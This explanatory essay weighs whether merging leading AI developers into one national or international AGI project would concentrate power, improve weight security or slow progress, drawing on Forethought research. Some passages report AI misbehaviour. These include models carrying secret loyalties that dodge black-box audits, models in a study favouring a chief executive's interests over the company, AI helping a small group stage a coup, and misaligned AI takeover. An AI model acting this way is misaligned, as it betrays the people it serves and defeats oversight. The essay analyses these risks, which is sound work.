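A state takeover after a serious incident seems the least unlikely of the four, because it needs only one government to change its mind. That government would most likely be American, so the result would be a national project with Chinese rivals a few months behind. A worldwide project would need the United States and China to change their minds at about the same time, while each could still hope to win.

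## What would a single project do to power, security and innovation?

A merger of the leading AI companies would create an organisation more powerful than any of them, with close ties to whichever government arranged it. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson gave this as their main reason for doubting that a single Western project would be a good idea. They were much less sure whether it would protect its model weights better, or work faster, than separate companies do.

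### How a merger concentrates power

The project would have the staff and computing power of all the companies that joined it, and nobody else in the West would have comparable models. If Anthropic's models were secretly biased towards Anthropic today, OpenAI's researchers could discover it and would have a commercial reason to announce it. After a merger, most of the people able to notice such a bias would work for the project.

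The public would probably also have less access to advanced AI. Companies sell their strong models quickly and fairly cheaply because customers can go elsewhere. A single project could keep its best systems for itself and the government. One reader of the essay thought people could wait a few more years for the benefits. Forethought replied that the worry was the imbalance of power during those years, which could make totalitarianism more likely. The reply is convincing if the project's private models are far ahead of the public ones. A gap of a few months would be less alarming, except during an intelligence explosion, when models might improve enormously in that time.

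A single project would probably also be closer to the government. A president has limited time for AI developers, and one project would get all of it, along with more help from the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The government would in turn depend on one supplier for its most important technology, so the project and the government would each find it harder to restrain the other.

Bostrom wants to keep the company and the government separate so that each can block the other. He also expects a company to be more open than a project run by security agencies. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned about it only after Roosevelt died. But private ownership doesn't guarantee independence. Bostrom notes that the US government has a great deal of control over defence contractors it doesn't own, because it is their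 main customer, grants their security clearances and places its own staff in their facilities.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that a government may need to centralise AI development to keep control of society and its monopoly on violence. A company whose AI could outfight the police would threaten any state's monopoly on violence. That is a good argument for strict oversight but a weaker one for a merger, because a merger would protect the government from the companies by removing one of the checks on state power.

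How much a merger concentrates power also depends on what would have happened without it. If one company was about to leave the rest behind, power would have become concentrated anyway. Hadshar and Davidson mention a case in which merging would spread power out. Separate American companies might get so far ahead of China that the United States could dominate the world, whereas a slower merged project would let China keep up. They don't give this possibility much weight.

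### Coups with fewer accomplices

In their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey, and coups can fail when enough soldiers and officials refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this protection.

The report identifies three conditions that would make such a coup easier. AI systems might be openly loyal to the head of an institution, they might be secretly loyal to somebody, or a few people might have sole access to the abilities a coup requires, such as hacking and military planning.

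A merger would make sole access to the best models much more likely. If the head of one of five companies used its best model to plan a coup, the government could use the other four companies' models to detect the plan and resist it. With a single project, the plotters might have the only models good enough to detect the plan or resist it.

A secret loyalty makes a model covertly serve a particular person or group while it appears to work normally. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) compares this with an ordinary backdoor, which makes a model do one fixed thing in response to a fixed trigger. A model with a broad secret loyalty would look for chances to help that person or group in many situations and could choose its own methods. The researchers built the first test models with narrow secret loyalties, which fall between a backdoor and a broad loyalty. Black-box audits,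 in which the auditor can question a model but can't look inside it, failed to detect these loyalties.

Auditors would have more evidence if they could examine the weights and the training data. In a single project, however, the people with the best opportunity to plant a secret loyalty might also decide what the auditors could see. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge in a footnote that competition is also dangerous, because a chief executive in a fierce race would find it easier to justify skipping the checks that might expose a secret loyalty.

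Models may also favour the person in charge without anyone plotting to make them do so. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), eight frontier models from different laboratories advised a fictional company on investments that required spending now for a payoff later. Across 5,757 trials, the models gave advice that served the chief executive's personal incentives, even at the company's expense. Giving biased investment advice is very different from helping with a coup, but a single project might use one family of models for most of its work, so a bias towards whoever was in charge could affect nearly everything its AI systems did.

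### An AI that obeys its owners perfectly

Solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger of a coup, because an AI system can be perfectly aligned with people who want to seize power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by William MacAskill and Hadshar, explains how control would pass to a project's leaders:

1. The first project to build AGI has to decide what principles to align it to.
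2. No set of principles covers every case, so someone has to settle unclear cases and approve changes. The obvious choice is the project's governing board.
3. If alignment works, the board controls the AGI and whatever systems the AGI goes on to build.
4. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the board may have more power than every government outside the project.

By then, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army very quickly and disarm other countries without bloodshed. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative. Progress would have to be very fast, continue for a long time and depend little on anyone outside the project.

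Better alignment could make a coup more likely, because plotters can't rely on an AI that might ignore them or pursue its own aims. Suppose misaligned AI always takes over, and aligned AI leads to a human coup 10% of the time. If alignment has a 50% chance of working, the risk of an AI takeover is 50% and the risk of a coup is 5%. Raising the chance of alignment to 90% cuts the risk of an AI takeover to 10% but increases the risk of a coup to 9%. The total risk falls from 55% to 19%, so alignment is still well worth having, but coups make up nearly half of the risk that remains.

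A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that if an AI seized a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, this would be good evidence that alignment worked. But the reader thought an attempted coup would help a misaligned AI take over, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with a lot of power when they couldn't easily use other people to control it.

Developers could instead train an AI to refuse to help anyone, including its owners, seize power illegally. This seems one of the most valuable things a single project could do. But the refusal would last only as long as nobody retrained the model, so the project's safety would depend on who could order the retraining and whether anyone could stop them.

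### Limits on the project, and who could remove them

Forethought's writers have suggested four main ways to restrain a single project. Several countries could control it together. They could divide the encrypted weights among themselves. The law could forbid the project from buying advertising, lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. Many private companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, which would give the public better access.

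MacAskill defends coalition control in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, arguing that each country would demand checks and balances for fear of losing power to the others. He also thinks few democratic leaders want to become autocrats, so the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. Suppose each of nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting to become an autocrat. If one of them runs the project, there is a 10% chance that this leader wants to become an autocrat, but the chance that at least five of the nine do is only about 0.09%.

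That figure is too optimistic for any real coalition. Democracies influence one another, so several might turn authoritarian in the same decade. In MacAskill's own plan, the United States would make most decisions without the other members' votes, so they could restrain it only on major questions. A coalition would also face less resistance from outside. *AGI and World Government* notes that a coalition would have more military and economic power than one country and might include the whole chip supply chain, so other countries would have little to threaten it with.

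Hadshar and Davidson's main objection is that a strong project could remove the limits placed on it. A company that stops serving its customers loses them to a competitor. If a single project cancelled other companies' licences to sell its models, it would lose some revenue, but no competitor would benefit, and by then the project might not need the money. They ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances, and say they haven't seen a plan that comes close to answering this.

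Limits on the project would last longest when someone outside it controls something the project can't replace. A ban on lobbying is easier to remove, because a legislature can repeal it, perhaps after the project's AI has helped to persuade it. By contrast, a founding country can physically switch off a data centre on its own soil, and suppliers of chip-making machines can refuse to deliver more of them. The suppliers would lose this power if the project's AI learned to make equally good machines.

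A private company that got far enough ahead could ignore its regulator too. Hadshar and Davidson would prevent this by requiring outside oversight of how the leading company trains and uses AI. The company would also have to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of its best model's effective computing power (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). If effective computing power at the frontier grew tenfold each year, the competitors would never be more than about a year behind.

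Governments could drop these rules as well. But the company's competitors would know when it was breaking them and would have the money and motive to fight their repeal, while a single project would have no competitors to object.

### Would the weights be safer?

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, and probably fewer models. It could spend more on protecting them than any one company can, and it would have the government's best security experts to help.

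A commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's essay used invented odds to illustrate the advantage. If a thief has a 50% chance of breaking into a single project, and an independent 50% chance of breaking into each of three companies, the chance of at least one theft from the companies is

1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88%.

If the thief had to divide its effort and had only a 33% chance at each company, it would still succeed at one or more of them about 70% of the time. For the three companies together to be as safe as the single project, each would have to keep the thief's chance below about 21%.

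The example treats the three attempts as independent, but one flaw in widely used software could let the thief into all three companies, which would bring their combined risk closer to that of a single target. The example also assumes that a merger wouldn't encourage the thief to try harder. If the merger raised the thief's chances from 50% to over 70%, the single project would be riskier.

Thieves might well try harder to steal a merged project's weights, because they would have more to gain. Today, stealing the leading company's weights would save a close rival only a few months. If a merged project were two years ahead, a theft could save two years. Hadshar and Davidson also think a merger might lead China to start serious attacks earlier, leaving less time to prepare. Early thefts would do less damage because the models would be weaker, but Forethought wasn't confident that strong security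 would be ready before the models became dangerous.

A merger might not reduce the number of people who could leak secrets either. In Forethought's example, the government replaces three companies of 100 staff each with a project of 1,000 people because it wants to beat China. If each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing secrets to a foreign government in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 26% with 300 staff and 63% with 1,000.

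An international project would have even more trouble with spies, especially if its staff had diplomatic protection, as Bostrom thinks they might. Another commenter expected member governments to run secret projects at home using what they learned from the shared one.

The government could also help several companies instead of merging them. Forethought expects that the government could protect two to five projects from most operations by the best-equipped states, and perhaps from those states' top-priority operations. It could either provide this protection or make it a condition of doing business. Companies would have a strong financial reason to comply, though auditors might find it hard to tell whether they had.

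A merger therefore makes theft less likely only if its better defences outweigh the stronger attacks it attracts, and nobody has good estimates of either. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that a merger would do more to stop criminals and smaller states than China, which has greater skill and would have the most reason to keep trying. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless or insecure single project could damage national security more than leaving the companies as they are.

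### Would one project be slower?

A merged project would have far more computing power than any one company but might use it badly. In a discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's essay, one commenter said it left out the most important consideration, which was that centralising would probably slow AI progress massively. Another participant credited the point to the alignment researcher John Wentworth and blamed bureaucracy for the expected slowdown.

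The commenter's example was nuclear fusion. In the 1960s, researchers on many small projects were learning quickly. Then a group of researchers argued for building one very large tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor of the kind ITER is now assembling. They won most of the government money for about half a century, and progress became very slow. The commenter suspects that much better designs went undiscovered because the money went to the tokamak.

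Someone else objected that fusion mostly had to wait for better magnets, electronics and manufacturing, so the field may have centralised because fusion was hard. A third participant replied that roughly half of today's fusion companies use other designs that date from the 1960s, and that researchers could have tried newer superconducting materials in tokamaks in the 1990s. The exchange shows how one large project can leave promising alternatives untested for decades, though it doesn't establish how much time fusion lost, since nobody has yet built a working fusion power station of any design.

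Competition also helps because nobody knows beforehand who will run a project well. Managers make many small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and when to give up on an idea. Suppose management quality is a random number between 0 and 1. On average, a single project would score 0.5 and the best of five companies would score about 0.83. A merged project could choose the best managers from its members, but a government might choose them for reasons other than ability.

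More computing power could still outweigh worse management. At the low end of Berg and Ho's estimate, pooling would give the project four times as much as the leading company has. If computing power were all that mattered, the project would have to waste three-quarters of it to fall back to that company's pace. AI research also needs good ideas, so a smaller amount of waste would erase the lead, but a merged project could be quite badly run and still be faster than any company is now.

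MacAskill would let the United States make everyday decisions, partly to limit bureaucracy, according to Forethought's overview of its series. This would also weaken the coalition's control. Requiring other countries to approve more decisions would slow the project but make it harder for the United States to abuse.

The commenter who expected a merger to slow AI progress seems to have considered this a reason to centralise, because slower progress would leave more time to solve alignment. Forethought replied that this was reasonable but that it didn't want bureaucracy to slow everything. A badly run project might be slow at safety research too.

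The timing of the delay also matters. MacAskill expects much more safety research to become possible once AI systems can do it, so he would rather gain time after that point than before it. But the project could easily lose most of its time to bureaucracy early, while people still do the research, and then rush when it got close to AGI. A slowdown also reduces the project's lead unless its foreign rivals slow down too.

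### Why Forethought's researchers reach different verdicts

Hadshar and Davidson published their tentative verdict against a single Western project in December 2024, and MacAskill published his tentative verdict for an international one in January 2026. The two rest on different premises:

| Premise | Hadshar and Davidson, 2024 | MacAskill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The project in question | One Western project, in practice mostly American | A coalition of democracies led by the United States |
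| The alternative | Several regulated companies | An American state project, regulated companies or a UN project |
| The benefit of having no competitor | Fairly small, because regulation could curb racing in the West and China would speed up | Potentially large, because the project could pause during an intelligence explosion |
| Whether limits on power would last | No existing plan looks nearly strong enough | Members would have reason to insist on checks |

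MacAskill's case for a coalition is strongest when the alternative is a purely American project. He argues that a coalition would do more to prevent a dictatorship and would be more likely to share the benefits with other countries. He prefers it to a UN project because it would be easier to set up, would concede less to authoritarian governments and couldn't be blocked in the Security Council, although it would have less legitimacy and China would be less likely to join. His main worries about choosing a coalition over regulated companies are much the same as Hadshar and Davidson's: concentrated power, bureaucracy and bad decisions.

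They also differ over whether the companies could stay independent. Hadshar and Davidson thought the government could get what it needed through contracts and partnerships, without merging the companies. *AGI and World Government* predicts that if a private company were about to build AGI, its government would step in and hastily set up a project without other countries. If that is right, relying on several well-regulated companies may not be an option by then, and planning a good coalition beforehand looks much wiser.

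Hadshar co-wrote both documents, and they don't contradict each other. The 2026 note covers only which arrangements would become more attractive if the first AGI project might turn into a world government, and leaves out the other factors in the choice. In that situation, a company's board would be a poor substitute for elected governments, because company law wasn't designed to control political power.

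The disagreement therefore depends a good deal on the expected size of the intelligence explosion. MacAskill increasingly doubts his own plan, partly because he now thinks an explosion driven by software alone is more likely to be fairly muted. A smaller explosion would make a monopoly less useful for safety and give competitors a better chance of restraining the leader, so his view is now closer to the 2024 verdict.

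Hadshar and Davidson say they might come to favour centralising if regulators couldn't control racing, if only a single project could protect its weights, or if someone designed checks that a powerful project couldn't discard. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and acknowledge that a higher risk could outweigh their worries about power. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% could accept everything they say about coups and still prefer a merger if it made misalignment much less likely.
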